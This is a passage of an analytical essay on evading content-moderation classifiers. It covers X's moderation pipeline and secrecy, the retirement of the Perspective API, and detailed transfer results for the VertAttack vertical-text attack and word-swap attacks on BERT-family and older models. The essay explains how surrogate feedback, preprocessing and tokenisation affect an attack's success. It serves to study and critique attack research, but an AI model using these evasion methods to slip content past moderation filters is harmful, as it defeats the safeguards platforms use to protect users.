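In this pipeline, the same words can lead to different outcomes depending on who posts them, under whose post, and what else is in the thread. Attack studies usually treat the target as a function that takes one text and returns a label, and a surrogate that takes single comments as input leaves out this context. Even a correct measurement of transfer to the language model could therefore lead to a wrong prediction of what happens to the comment.

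A second part of the code grades replies from 0 to 3, and a grade of 0 triggers the label. Names in this part suggest that the grader is Grok 4 Mini, with a version of Grok 4.1 Fast as a fallback, so the grading model may change from moment to moment. A grade with only four levels would also give little feedback to a word-by-word search, even if an attacker could see the grade.

Other systems are probably no simpler. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes social feeds as ranked by interconnected models, sometimes dozens, whose predictions are weighted differently as conditions change. X's spam code shows that moderation can work similarly.

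Human review also affects whether an altered post stays up. A reviewer who reads the post should still recognise the violation. But if the classifier selects the posts for review, one that evades it may never reach a reviewer unless another user reports it. An outsider would need to know the order of these steps to predict the outcome, and platforms seldom have to publish it in detail.

### The reasons for secrecy

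Twitter and X both said they withheld their moderation systems because they feared people would game them, and some outsiders share that fear. Before the 2023 release, the security researcher Damon McCoy warned in NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk’s plan to open source the twitter algorithm won’t solve anything* that revealing too much could create security problems and that people might exploit machine-learning systems in subtle ways. He also said that bad actors were already probing the system, which weakens the argument for secrecy somewhat, since they were evidently learning about the system without a release.

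X has not applied the argument for secrecy very consistently. It published exact follower cut-offs, which a spammer could use directly, but withheld prompts, whose effect on a language model is harder to predict. Its public explanations also include no measurement of how much protection the secrecy provides.

Privacy is a better reason for withholding training data, which may contain deleted posts, private reports and moderators' work. It is also a reason to withhold weights, because a model can retain parts of its training texts. It is not a reason to withhold a model's name or the cut-off score for removal, since neither contains anybody's posts.

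Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. When researchers request data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a very large platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security. Article 42 also lets these platforms redact published audit and risk reports, so Onyx Digital Intelligence is not quite right to call the Article 40 exception the only one of its kind in the Act. Neither exception covers the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 17, so Bax's main conclusion still holds. X can't cite an exemption from those duties, though it doesn't need one to withhold its prompts.

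A website that buys moderation from a supplier may have agreed not to describe the product. Such contracts are usually private, so it is hard to know how often they prevent disclosure. Twitter and X did not cite such a contract as a reason in their announcements.

Frequent updates are a weaker excuse for not describing a model, because a site could date each disclosure and say when the model changes. A description of a model that is retrained every month does go out of date, and the 2023 code was released once and then neglected. But X says it designed its 2026 repository for regular updates, so the company apparently thinks this problem can be solved.

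Because the pipeline is complex, an outsider can learn only so much from one model's name, and a platform might reasonably say that it has no single "classifier" to disclose. It could still publish the steps and the models used in each, and X did much of this for reply spam.

### The case for disclosure

Critics have long said that transparency reports serve public relations more than accountability. Zornetta (2026) repeats this criticism and argues that transparency is meaningful only if it is reliable and outsiders can verify it. Zornetta sees the audits under Article 37 as one of the Act's most important answers to this problem.

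X's code release revealed the exemption that Onyx Digital Intelligence describes for government and high-reputation accounts. X's announcement did not mention the exemption, and Bax found no earlier reporting on it. A total of removed posts or a list of a user's own labels would not have revealed it. The code also counts how often X skips a label for this reason, but Bax could not find that number in any publication.

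To find out whether a classifier makes more mistakes on, say, one dialect than another, an auditor needs to run it on chosen texts and have people judge the results, because a description of the model can't replace testing. This is a strong argument for giving auditors access to the model, but that access could be confidential. Publishing the model would help attackers as well as the many researchers whom no regulator has approved.

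Users' appeals are a less clear reason for disclosure. Someone who loses a post because a classifier missed a joke or a quotation would like to know what it reacted to. X's code may not help much, because where it stores the model's reasoning, it keeps only the last 500 characters, which might begin mid-sentence. But under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone, so a reviewer can read the post and correct the mistake without the user knowing which model made it. Secrecy does more harm when the errors form a pattern, because no single appeal will show it.

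So far, enforcement has focused on other kinds of transparency. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first such decision under the Act. The decision concerned X's blue checkmark, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data.

### Public services and downloadable models

The clearest exception to secrecy has been the Perspective API, which Le and colleagues attacked. A Google team released it in 2017. That June, according to the technology news site OODA Loop, The New York Times announced that the tool would help it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. By 2021, Google's Jigsaw unit was handling about 500 million Perspective requests a day.

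When a newspaper disclosed that it used Perspective, outsiders knew which model scored its comments and could apply to use the same service. Some of the research data was also public. Jigsaw's *Research* describes a competition based on about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. But an attacker would still not have known the score at which the newspaper held back a comment, or how its moderators used the scores.

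This exception will soon end. Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end after 31 December. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February. It says AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and it offers no direct help moving to a replacement.

Some operators are turning to general language models instead. Discourse's software runs many online communities and has a public plug-in for Perspective. On its support forum, users discussed replacing Perspective with a general model and suggested recent versions of Google's Gemini. A forum that switches may disclose less than before, even if it names the model, because it can write its own instructions for the model and keep them private. Perspective's toxicity score relied on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity for every customer.

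Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another partial exception. Some are made for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, which checks text and images against a list of hazards, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, which classifies text according to a policy the operator writes. If a site ran one of these unchanged and said so, an attacker would have white-box access. But the public release of a model doesn't reveal which sites use it. X's spam code refers to Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, but Bax could not tell which version X runs or whether X had altered it.

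An attacker who identifies the right base model still doesn't know several things about the deployed classifier. The operator may have trained it further (fine-tuned it) on local examples, such as comments that the site's moderators removed. Retraining Gröndahl and Asokan's random forest on identical data was enough to weaken both query-based attacks on it. Fine-tuned language models may be more stable under retraining, but local data changes a model more than a different random start does.

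The platform's policy also matters. In its 2023 notes, Twitter said that the content its toxicity model detected did not violate its terms of service, while its abuse model looked for content that did. An insult could therefore be rated toxic and still be allowed on the platform. An attacker using a surrogate trained to detect toxicity would be trying to lower a score that had little to do with removal.

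An attack can succeed on one site and fail on another with the same model weights and policy if their thresholds differ. Suppose two forums run the same model, which scores an abusive comment at 0.95, and an attacker's edits lower the score to 0.75. The first forum removes comments that score above 0.7 and the second removes those above 0.9, so the edited comment stays up only on the second. An attacker testing on a private copy with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would record a failure for both forums.

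## VertAttack: the same attack with matching and differing classifiers

An attacker who can't find out which classifier a website runs has to prepare the text using a different one. Rusert measured how much this weakens an attack called VertAttack. He ran it on the same texts with feedback from the target classifier and with feedback from other classifiers, so any difference in the results comes from the feedback.

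VertAttack selects words with the usual greedy loop and rewrites each one vertically, one letter per line. If the label had not changed after an hour, Rusert recorded a failure and left the text unaltered.

Every letter of the original stays in the text, so a person who notices the layout can still read it. A classifier receives the characters row by row, so spaces or other text separate the letters of a rewritten word.

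The tests used up to 1,000 texts from each of five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | Sort news into world, sports, business, or science and technology | 38 words |
| SST-2 | Label film reviews positive or negative | 20 words |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Label film reviews positive or negative | 21 words |
| CoLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 8 words |
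| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 28 words |

The classifiers were fine-tuned versions of four related models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT that shares parameters across layers) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). The attack was slow, so Rusert did not run every model on every dataset. His main results cover 16 cases in which the feedback classifier was also the target and 36 in which the two differed.

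### The news results

The results for AG News show how much depends on which classifier gives the feedback. Each figure is the target's accuracy after the attack.

| Target | No attack | Feedback from BERT | Feedback from ALBERT | Feedback from RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 4.7% | 60.2% | 86.9% |
| ALBERT | 94.2% | 43.7% | 8.0% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% | 25.9% | 31.2% | 20.2% |

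VertAttack lowers RoBERTa's accuracy to 25.9% when it uses BERT's feedback, almost as low as the 20.2% it reaches with RoBERTa's own. The attack nearly fails in the opposite direction, as texts prepared with RoBERTa's feedback lower BERT's accuracy by only 7.3 points, to 86.9%.

Rusert reports accuracies instead of transfer rates, but the accuracies put limits on the transfer rates. With RoBERTa's feedback, the attack flipped RoBERTa's label on at least 74.5% of the texts, and BERT mislabelled 13.1% of all the texts. Even if all of BERT's errors were on texts that had flipped RoBERTa's label, the transfer rate would be at most 13.1 ÷ 74.5, or just under 18%. With BERT's feedback, the attack flipped BERT's label on 89.5% of the texts, and RoBERTa mislabelled 74.1% of all the texts. At most 10.5 points of those errors can be outside the flipped texts, so the transfer rate from BERT to RoBERTa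 is at least 71%. The hour limit can't explain the gap, because a transfer rate counts only texts on which the attack succeeded.

The most likely explanation is that the two models treat blank space differently. VertAttack adds line breaks and padding as well as breaking up words. In a later test on Rotten Tomatoes, Rusert stripped the extra spaces from the finished texts before the target classified them. This did not change BERT's accuracy, whichever model had given the feedback, so BERT was apparently already ignoring the spaces. RoBERTa's accuracy on texts prepared with its own feedback rose from 25.8% to 59.8%, so the spacing had caused more than half of the original drop.

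If the same thing happened on AG News, a search guided by RoBERTa would often have stopped after a word or two because the padding had already caused RoBERTa to misclassify the article. BERT would then have received an article with nearly all its words intact. Padding does not help a search guided by BERT, so that search has to break up the words that indicate the topic. RoBERTa then receives both the broken words and the padding.

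This remains an inference, since Rusert did not repeat the spacing test on the news articles or compare how many words each search altered. One of his other results fits it. When he stripped the spaces during the search as well, RoBERTa's feedback could reflect only the broken words, and the finished film reviews lowered BERT's accuracy to 44.8% instead of 56.3%. (They did less damage to ALBERT than before, with accuracy at 45.5% instead of 38.1%, so the change did not help against every target.)

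The imbalance between BERT and RoBERTa is mostly confined to news. On Rotten Tomatoes it is smaller but in the same direction, as RoBERTa loses 42 points when the attack uses BERT's feedback and BERT loses 29 when it uses RoBERTa's. On the other three datasets, the two losses differ by less than 4 points.

### Average losses

The next table shows the average accuracy drop for each target, in percentage points, across the datasets Rusert tested it on. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

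| Target | Feedback from the target | Feedback from another model | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.1 | 35.7 | 47% |
| ALBERT | 75.9 | 43.3 | 57% |
| RoBERTa | 72.3 | 45.4 | 63% |
| DistilBERT | 58.7 | 39.1 | 67% |

Across all pairs, the average drop is 72.7 points when the attacker uses feedback from the target classifier. It is 41.0 points, a little over half as large, when the feedback comes from a different classifier.

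Rusert tested DistilBERT only on CoLA and QNLI. On those two datasets BERT's averages are 66.3 and 40.3 points, so much of the apparent difference between DistilBERT and the rest comes from the choice of datasets.

An average is also of little use for predicting how well a particular attacker will do. Transferred attacks lower the target's accuracy by about 40 points on average on both AG News and SST-2, but the six drops range from 36 to 46 points on SST-2 and from 7 to 69 on AG News.

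Rusert ran a separate test on offensive posts, using BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, another pretrained model of the same period. The posts came from OLID, a public dataset of offensive language, and he attacked only those that carried the label "offensive". Before the attack the classifiers caught 77% or 78% of them. With the target's own feedback they caught between 0% and 1.3%, and with another model's feedback between 12.9% and 27.5%. The average drop was 77 points in the first case and 56 in the second. (He gives the number of posts as 260, but the percentages work only for 240.)

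The attack therefore transferred best on offensive language. However, a test set with no harmless posts can't show whether a classifier is making errors on both kinds of post or just labeling every post harmless.

### Two older attacks on the same reviews

Rusert compared VertAttack with two other attacks on the same Rotten Tomatoes reviews. BERT-ATTACK replaces important words with words that BERT suggests, and TEXTBUGGER inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters. The figures are average accuracies after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

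| Attack | Feedback from the target | Feedback from another model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 9.5% | 66.5% |
| VertAttack | 15.7% | 47.0% |
| TEXTBUGGER | 33.5% | 78.1% (as stated) |

BERT-ATTACK is the stronger attack when the feedback model and the deployed classifier match, but when they differ, VertAttack lowers accuracy by almost 20 points more. Accuracy on the unaltered reviews averages 86.3% across the three targets. Measured from that baseline, BERT-ATTACK loses about three quarters of its effect when the classifiers differ, and VertAttack loses less than half.

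The TEXTBUGGER row in the detailed results contains an error. For texts prepared with BERT's feedback, it lists 52.3% for ALBERT and 74.8% for RoBERTa, the same figures as in the BERT-ATTACK row above it. The same error appears in the conference proceedings. With those two figures, TEXTBUGGER's transferred accuracy would average 72.6% instead of the stated 78.1%. Rusert's overall average for the attack, 63.2%, is consistent with 78.1%, so he probably calculated both from the correct figures and then copied the wrong ones into the table. The two correct values would have to average about 80%.

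Two more TEXTBUGGER figures look odd because BERT and RoBERTa score 85.8% and 91.6% on texts prepared with ALBERT's feedback, slightly more than their 85.4% and 88.6% on the unaltered reviews. A few edits may have accidentally corrected old mistakes, or the two sets of figures may not count quite the same texts. Neither problem changes the ranking, because TEXTBUGGER comes last in transfer with either average. These tests did not cover transfer to commercial services, which TEXTBUGGER's developers had measured in 2018.

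The comparison covers only one dataset and three related models, and the two attacks change the text in different ways. BERT-ATTACK leaves a line of ordinary words, which a second classifier may well classify correctly. VertAttack puts the most informative words into a form that none of these classifiers learned.

### Shared weakness or lost information

Transfer between classifiers usually suggests that they share a weakness. Two models may both rely too heavily on the word "charming", for example, so a synonym that defeats one also defeats the other. But if an attack hides the words that indicate the correct label, a second classifier will fail simply because it has too little information left. It would then have to guess or give every text the same label.

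The two causes should affect accuracy differently. A classifier that guesses between two equally common labels is right about half the time. For accuracy to fall far below that, the attack has to push the target classifier towards the wrong label.

When the feedback classifier differs from the deployed one, the six accuracies on SST-2 range from 46.7% to 57.7% and average 52.1%. Those on Rotten Tomatoes range from 40.2% to 56.3% and average 47.0%. Rusert notes that always choosing the more common label on Rotten Tomatoes would score 53.3%. Most of the transferred results on film reviews are therefore close to the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the text.

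CoLA gives a better test because its labels are unbalanced. It consists of example sentences from the linguistics literature, and *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) reports that 70.5% of them are acceptable. The test labels are private, so Rusert probably drew his sentences from the two development sets. *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) lists 69.3% and 68.6% of the sentences in these sets as acceptable, so a classifier that called every sentence unacceptable would have an accuracy of about 31%.

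Ten of the twelve transferred accuracies on CoLA lie between 29.9% and 35.4%, and the mean of all twelve is 32.5%. This is well below the 50% expected from random guessing and very near the score for always answering "unacceptable". The classifiers may be labelling almost everything "unacceptable" because a sentence with its letters spread over several lines looks ill-formed. If so, the attack transfers to nearly every acceptable sentence and hardly any unacceptable ones, whichever model provided the feedback.

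Rusert does not draw this conclusion, which is an inference from totals. A breakdown of the classifiers' answers by label would confirm or refute it, but he doesn't give one. He also did not try rewriting randomly chosen words, so his results don't show how much choosing words with the surrogate adds to the attack's effect.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) filled part of the gap with a follow-up study, *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations*, which tested twelve language models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3. They used GPT-4o mini to pick the important words, so the attack used no feedback from at least ten of the tested models. They sampled 100 texts per dataset, with evenly balanced labels. On CoLA, rewriting two words per sentence reduced the models' accuracy from between 75% and 90% to between 47% and 52%. A model that always answered "unacceptable" would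 score 50% on this balanced sample and about 31% on Rusert's sentences, so models defaulting to that answer could explain both sets of results.

Li, Wang and colleagues also broke down some answers by label on two other datasets, where the answers of the model they examined collapsed towards one label. Before the change, the model correctly classified 43 of 50 toxic comments and 46 of 50 harmless ones. With four words rewritten in each comment, it correctly classified 14 of the toxic comments and 48 of the harmless ones. On SST-2, the model labelled 80 of 100 reviews positive, including 41 of the 54 negative ones.

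The toxicity result suggests another explanation for the low accuracy on offensive posts. A filter that no longer recognises the offensive words will tend to classify a post as inoffensive, which is always an error when the test set contains only offensive posts. Accuracies of 13% to 28% can therefore arise without a weakness specific to one pair of models. The model in the follow-up study caught 28% of the toxic comments after the change, though its comments came from a different dataset.

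DistilBERT provides some evidence against a shared weakness as the main cause. It was trained to imitate BERT, so it should share more quirks with BERT than with RoBERTa. On CoLA, however, DistilBERT scores 33.1% on texts prepared with BERT's feedback and 33.5% on those prepared with RoBERTa's. On QNLI the figures are 60.8% and 63.1%. Using feedback from the more closely related model gains the attacker about 2 points at most.

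Lost information can't explain the whole drop in accuracy, however. Texts altered using RoBERTa's feedback lower ALBERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes to 40.2%. With 1,000 reviews, random guessing would rarely score more than about 3 points away from 50%, and always giving the same answer would score at least 46.7%. On CoLA, texts altered using ALBERT's feedback lower RoBERTa's accuracy to 20.3%, well below the 31% from always answering "unacceptable". In these pairs, the surrogate's feedback seems to have led the attack to changes that also mislead the target.

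On AG News and QNLI, the target classifiers' accuracy often stays above chance. AG News has four categories, so random guessing would score about 25%. RoBERTa falls to that level when the attack uses BERT's feedback, but BERT and ALBERT keep between 44% and 87%. A news article usually contains several words that reveal its topic, so hiding the ones one model relies on can leave plenty for another to use. In QNLI, the attack leaves the question unchanged, and the targets score between 61% and 68%.

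Rusert found that BERT was more accurate on texts in which VertAttack had rewritten a larger share of the words, which seems at first to contradict the idea of lost information. He suggests that this is partly because VertAttack, unlike some other attacks, adds no new words that might confuse the classifier. The stopping rule alone could also produce this pattern, because the search stops early on texts that are easy to flip and rewrites many words only in texts where it keeps failing. When Li, Wang and colleagues set the number of rewritten words themselves, accuracy fell as the number rose, then levelled off.

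The classifier loses the information in vertical words, but their letters are still in the text. Rusert wrote a program that puts these words back together before the text reaches the target classifier. This returned accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes to between 82.6% and 88.4% for every combination of feedback and target classifier, close to the accuracy on unaltered reviews. A later version of the attack added random letters, which made the repair much less effective but also left most readers unable to judge the reviews reliably. In the follow-up study, including three worked examples in the prompt restored GPT-4 and GPT-4o to about their original accuracy, while asking them to reason step by step made little difference.

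### Preprocessing as a second mismatch

Two classifiers with identical parameters can still receive different input, because the operator may clean the text first. Rusert tested two cleaning steps on Rotten Tomatoes. One strips extra spaces. The other, which he calls segmenting, removes the spaces and then uses a word list to split the letters back into words. The table below shows accuracy after the attack, and the attacker has the right model in every case. "Target only" means that only the target cleans the text, and "both" means that the attacker's copy applies the same step.

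| Model | No cleaning | Spaces stripped, target only | Spaces stripped, both | Segmented, target only | Segmented, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 10.0% |
| ALBERT | 14.7% | 29.7% | 13.6% | 49.2% | 4.7% |
| RoBERTa | 25.8% | 59.8% | 9.4% | 62.8% | 8.2% |

When only the target segments the text, ALBERT's accuracy after the attack rises from 14.7% to 49.2%. That is slightly higher than its accuracy when the feedback comes from BERT or RoBERTa and neither side cleans the text. An attacker who has the exact model but doesn't know about the cleaning step may therefore do no better than one who has the wrong model. Rusert likewise says that the attack then becomes a transfer problem.

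The protection disappears when the attacker's copy of the classifier includes the same cleaning step. ALBERT then falls to 4.7%, lower than with no cleaning, and RoBERTa falls from 25.8% to 8.2%. The cleaning steps therefore hardly repair the text. They help in the mismatched case because the attacker's search used uncleaned text, which the target never sees. Only the program that reassembles the vertical words removes the damage.

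The effects of the two mismatches are not additive. When the attacker has the wrong model and neither side cleans the text, the targets average 47.0% accuracy after the attack. Segmenting the text on the target's side alone raises that to 51.0%, and adding the same step to the attacker's surrogate lowers it to 47.5%. An attacker with the wrong model therefore gains only 3.5 points from learning how the target prepares its text. This again fits the idea that most transferred attacks on these reviews have already pushed the target's accuracy close to chance, so another mismatch has little further effect.

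A test with text recognition gave a similar result. Rusert turned the altered reviews into images and had Tesseract, a free program that reads text from images, convert them back before classification, a step the search had not included. With the target's own model as feedback, this raised accuracies from 6.7–13.6% to 35.7–40.5%. With another model's feedback, they averaged just over 47% both before and after. Rusert writes that the classifiers in this test segmented the text, but the starting figures match those he reports elsewhere for stripped spaces, so it is unclear whether the classifiers segmented the text or stripped its spaces.

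These results show that "same model" can be a misleading description in any attack study, because a public copy of a website's classifier gives accurate feedback only if the attacker preprocesses the text as the website does. That preprocessing can be as minor as removing double spaces, which an operator might do for unrelated reasons and not mention.

### What readers could understand

The human evaluation of VertAttack used only Rotten Tomatoes reviews, 100 attacked and 100 original. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was correct on 77% of the attacked reviews and 81% of the originals, a gap that could easily be chance with samples of this size. All three workers were correct on 47% of the attacked reviews and 49% of the originals. The instructions did not mention vertical reading, so the workers had to notice the layout themselves.

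Rusert showed the reviews as images, which kept every letter in place. Many websites do not preserve line breaks and repeated spaces, and he acknowledges that the text would be much harder to read there. The post might still get past the classifier, but readers would see scattered letters, so the attack would fail by the usual definition.

Nobody checked whether people could still classify the attacked news articles, CoLA sentences or offensive posts. This matters most for CoLA, because people don't always agree with its labels even when the sentences are unaltered. Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics students judge a sample of these sentences, and the majority judgment matched the corpus's label on only 87% of them. A reader might also judge a grammatical sentence unacceptable because some of its words run down the page, in which case the classifier's "error" would be a reasonable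 answer.

The choice of models limits how far the results apply. All the models are pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT. They date from 2018 or 2019 and are small by current standards. Rusert expected simpler classifiers to do no better but did not test any. He also did not train second copies of his targets, so there is no base transfer rate to compare the losses with.

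VertAttack presents its results on offensive posts as evidence that the attack could cause trouble on popular social media sites. The classifiers were public ones trained on the same dataset that supplied the posts. They classified each post without information about its author or thread, and no human reviewed the posts. Nothing was submitted to a live website.

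## Which differences between models reduce transfer

Rusert's classifiers differed in several ways, including size, pretraining and how they split text, so we can't tell from his results which difference weakened the attack. Yuan and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing one property at a time.

One study compared 63 classifiers on each of two datasets, AG News and short film reviews. Sixty were LSTMs, BiLSTMs (which read a text in both directions) or convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short runs of text. The other three, called the BERT family in the study, were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The adversarial examples came from two attacks that replace words with dictionary synonyms of the same part of speech. One, PWWS, uses a greedy search much like TextFooler's, and the other uses a genetic algorithm.

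### What each difference costs

One study, for example, measured the effect of architecture on transfer to a two-layer, word-based LSTM by attacking a BiLSTM and a convolutional network, also two-layer and word-based, and testing the altered texts on the LSTM. It compared each transfer rate with the target's base transfer rate to keep the target's general vulnerability from distorting the result.

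The table shows how far transfer fell below the base rate, in percentage points, when surrogate and target differed in one respect.

| Difference | News, PWWS | News, genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

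An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. Some of the classifiers started with random embeddings and others with pretrained ones such as GloVe or word2vec. Capacity here means the number of layers, which ranged from one to six.

The order is the same in all four columns, but the gaps are tiny under the genetic attack. Architecture, embedding and capacity are within half a point of each other on news, and the study gives no margins of error. For a single pair of models, a rate measured on 500 texts has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise, but a difference of 0.2 points is still weak evidence for ranking embedding above capacity. Tokenisation's lead is more believable, especially on film reviews.

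The small losses are also hard to interpret without knowing how often genetic examples fool a retrained copy of the target. If that rate is 90%, losing 3 points leaves transfer almost intact, but if it is 6%, the same loss cuts transfer in half.

The researchers also left out the language model that normally filters the genetic attack's replacement words, because it would have removed 65% of them on average. The search could therefore use odd replacements that the published attack would reject, and some of these might cause errors in any model. So the ranking is well supported for a greedy word-swapping attack but much less so for attacks in general.

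### How tokenisation affects a word swap

The next table shows transfer rates between groups of models on AG News under PWWS. The word-based models are those that started with random embeddings. ELMo is a pretrained component that represents each word using its characters and its context. The study counts classifiers built on ELMo as using both words and characters.

| Surrogate | Target: words | Target: characters | Target: ELMo | Target: BERT family |
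|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Characters | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT family (word pieces) | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Attacks transfer poorly between word-based and character-based models in both directions. An example in the study's appendix suggests why. In a news story that begins "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", the study replaces "Storage" with each of eight candidates and records how far the logarithm of the correct label's score falls in 21 of the models.

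In all twelve word-based models, five of the eight candidate replacements, including "entrepot" and "repositing", lower the score by the same amount to two decimal places. These models had probably not learned the five words and so replaced each with the same placeholder for unknown words. For such a model, swapping in a rare synonym in effect deletes the original word. A character-based model still receives the synonym's letters, and a word-piece model receives fragments of it, so the same swap affects them differently.

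The search would also choose different words for different models. "Depot" had the largest effect on nine of the twelve word-based models. On one character-based model, "depot" had almost no effect and "repositing" had the largest. No candidate had much effect on the BERT family.

Adversarial examples made against one ELMo classifier fool another 67.9% of the time, the highest rate in the table. Examples made against other kinds of model fool the ELMo classifiers only 30% to 41% of the time, so these classifiers are not unusually easy to fool in general. Sharing a pretrained component therefore seems to raise transfer considerably. Sharing ready-made word embeddings raises it less, since the rate among word-based models that start from GloVe is 50.3%. Among BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which were each pretrained separately, the rate is 39.6%. These results give some support to Przybyła and colleagues'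 expectation that an attack on one adapted copy of a public model will work on others, though ELMo is a 2018 system and the study did not test separately adapted copies of BERT.

ELMo also inflates the average drop in transfer attributed to tokenisation, because its base rate is so high that surrogates of any other kind fall far short of it. A rough check is to leave out the ELMo classifiers and compare each rate with the average inside the target's own group. Transfer then falls by 17 to 20 points between word and character models and by 3 to 11 points among LSTMs, BiLSTMs and convolutional networks, so tokenisation still has the largest effect.

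However, the newest models in the study date from 2019. Most current language models split text into word pieces, so two of them are unlikely to differ as much as a word-based network and a character-based one. Their word-piece vocabularies differ, but the study doesn't show how much that affects transfer.

### Transfer depends on the direction

Grouping the same news results by architecture shows that a good surrogate for one model can be a poor one the other way round.

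| Surrogate | Target: LSTM | Target: BiLSTM | Target: convolutional | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| Convolutional | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial examples from LSTMs fool BERT-family models 19.0% of the time, less than half the 39.6% rate for examples from within that family. Examples from the BERT family fool LSTMs 35.7% of the time, about four fifths of the rate among LSTMs. How similar two models appear can therefore depend heavily on which one supplies the examples.

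For each of the three other architectures, the BERT family is the second best of the three outside surrogates, so this table doesn't really support Yuan and colleagues' summary that examples from the BERT family transfer slightly worse than others. Its examples do transfer worse to word-based models than examples from other word-based models, but they transfer better to character-based ones.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the BERT family differs from the older networks in tokenisation and pretraining too. The researchers suggest that both differences help to explain the family's resistance to transferred examples. The amount of pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. RoBERTa learned from far more text than BERT, yet in the study's results for individual model pairs, examples from a two-layer LSTM fool BERT 12% of the time, RoBERTa 17%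 and ALBERT 19%.

Their other explanation is that the BERT family spreads its "attention" over more words. They measured this by replacing each word of the HP story in turn with the unknown-word placeholder and recording how much the log score for the correct label fell. Most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT family drew on more of the text.

If this pattern is general, it would explain the difference between the two directions. A search guided by an LSTM can stop once it has changed the two or three words the LSTM relies on, so BERT can still use the rest of the article. A search guided by BERT has to change more words, which are likely to include the ones the LSTM relies on.

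The published evidence for this account comes from one example sentence. None of the eight replacements for "Storage" lowered a BERT-family model's log score by more than 0.02. A model that depends on many words would give this result, but so would a very confident model that depends heavily on one word. Suppose a swap lowers the correct label's score from 0.9999 to 0.99. The odds in favour of the label fall about a hundredfold, but the natural logarithm of the score falls by only 0.01, so the log odds would have been a better measure.

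The word-based models also reacted differently from one another. "Depot" had no measurable effect on two of them but lowered another's log score by 6.38, dividing the score by about 590. In Rusert's results on news, models in the BERT family also differed from one another.

### Shared accidents in the training data

According to Yuan and colleagues, adversarial examples transfer partly because models trained on the same data learn the same misleading associations. If a neutral word happens to appear mostly in positive reviews, an LSTM and a convolutional network can both learn to associate it with praise.

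Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures such associations. For a word w and a label z, it is

PMI(w, z) = log₂ [ p(w, z) / (p(w) × p(z)) ]

where p(w, z) is the probability of finding the word and the label together, and p(w) and p(z) are their separate probabilities. If the two are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is 0. Suppose a word appears in 4 of 10,000 reviews, half of all the reviews are positive, and all 4 are among the positive ones. The probability of word and label together is 0.0004, the product of the separate probabilities is 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002, and the PMI is log₂ 2 = 1.

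One pair of words from the film reviews is "bizarre" and "outlandish". In the study, "bizarre" has a value of 5.478 for both labels, so it favours neither, while "outlandish" has 6.478 for positive and 0 for negative. These values are not on the usual scale, and the paper prints the formula without the logarithm. But the positive value for "outlandish" is exactly 1.000 higher than that for "bizarre", which is what a base-2 logarithm gives for a word found only in positive reviews. The 0 apparently marks a word that never occurs in negative reviews.

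Replacing "bizarre" with "outlandish" in a negative review therefore strengthens the link with "positive" by 1.000 and weakens the link with "negative" by 5.478. The researchers add the two changes, for a total of 6.478, and use such totals to rank possible swaps. The total is partly arbitrary because it uses 0 as the logarithm for a word that never occurs with a label, when the actual value would be minus infinity.

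"Outlandish" is hardly more positive than "bizarre", and a larger set of reviews would probably contain both positive and negative uses. The values for another listed pair are even stranger, since they imply that "toilet" appears only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones.

The researchers then chose swaps from these statistics alone, without any classifier, and changed up to 30% of the words in each text. Averaged over all 63 models, the attack success rate was 79.0% on film reviews and 39.6% on news. For the BERT family it was 45.1% and 19.7%. The researchers report these rates as shares of texts but don't state whether they include texts that the models had already mislabelled. Replacement rules that also drew on several models' scores did better, so word counts don't capture everything the models have in common.

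Some of these successes may not be classifier errors. One swap listed for positive reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre", which is harsher, and a reader might agree with a classifier that then labels the review negative. The study reports no human check of the altered texts. Words that a dictionary lists as synonyms may not be interchangeable in a given sentence, and an attack that replaces nearly a third of the words has many chances to change the meaning.

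### Surrogates trained on other data

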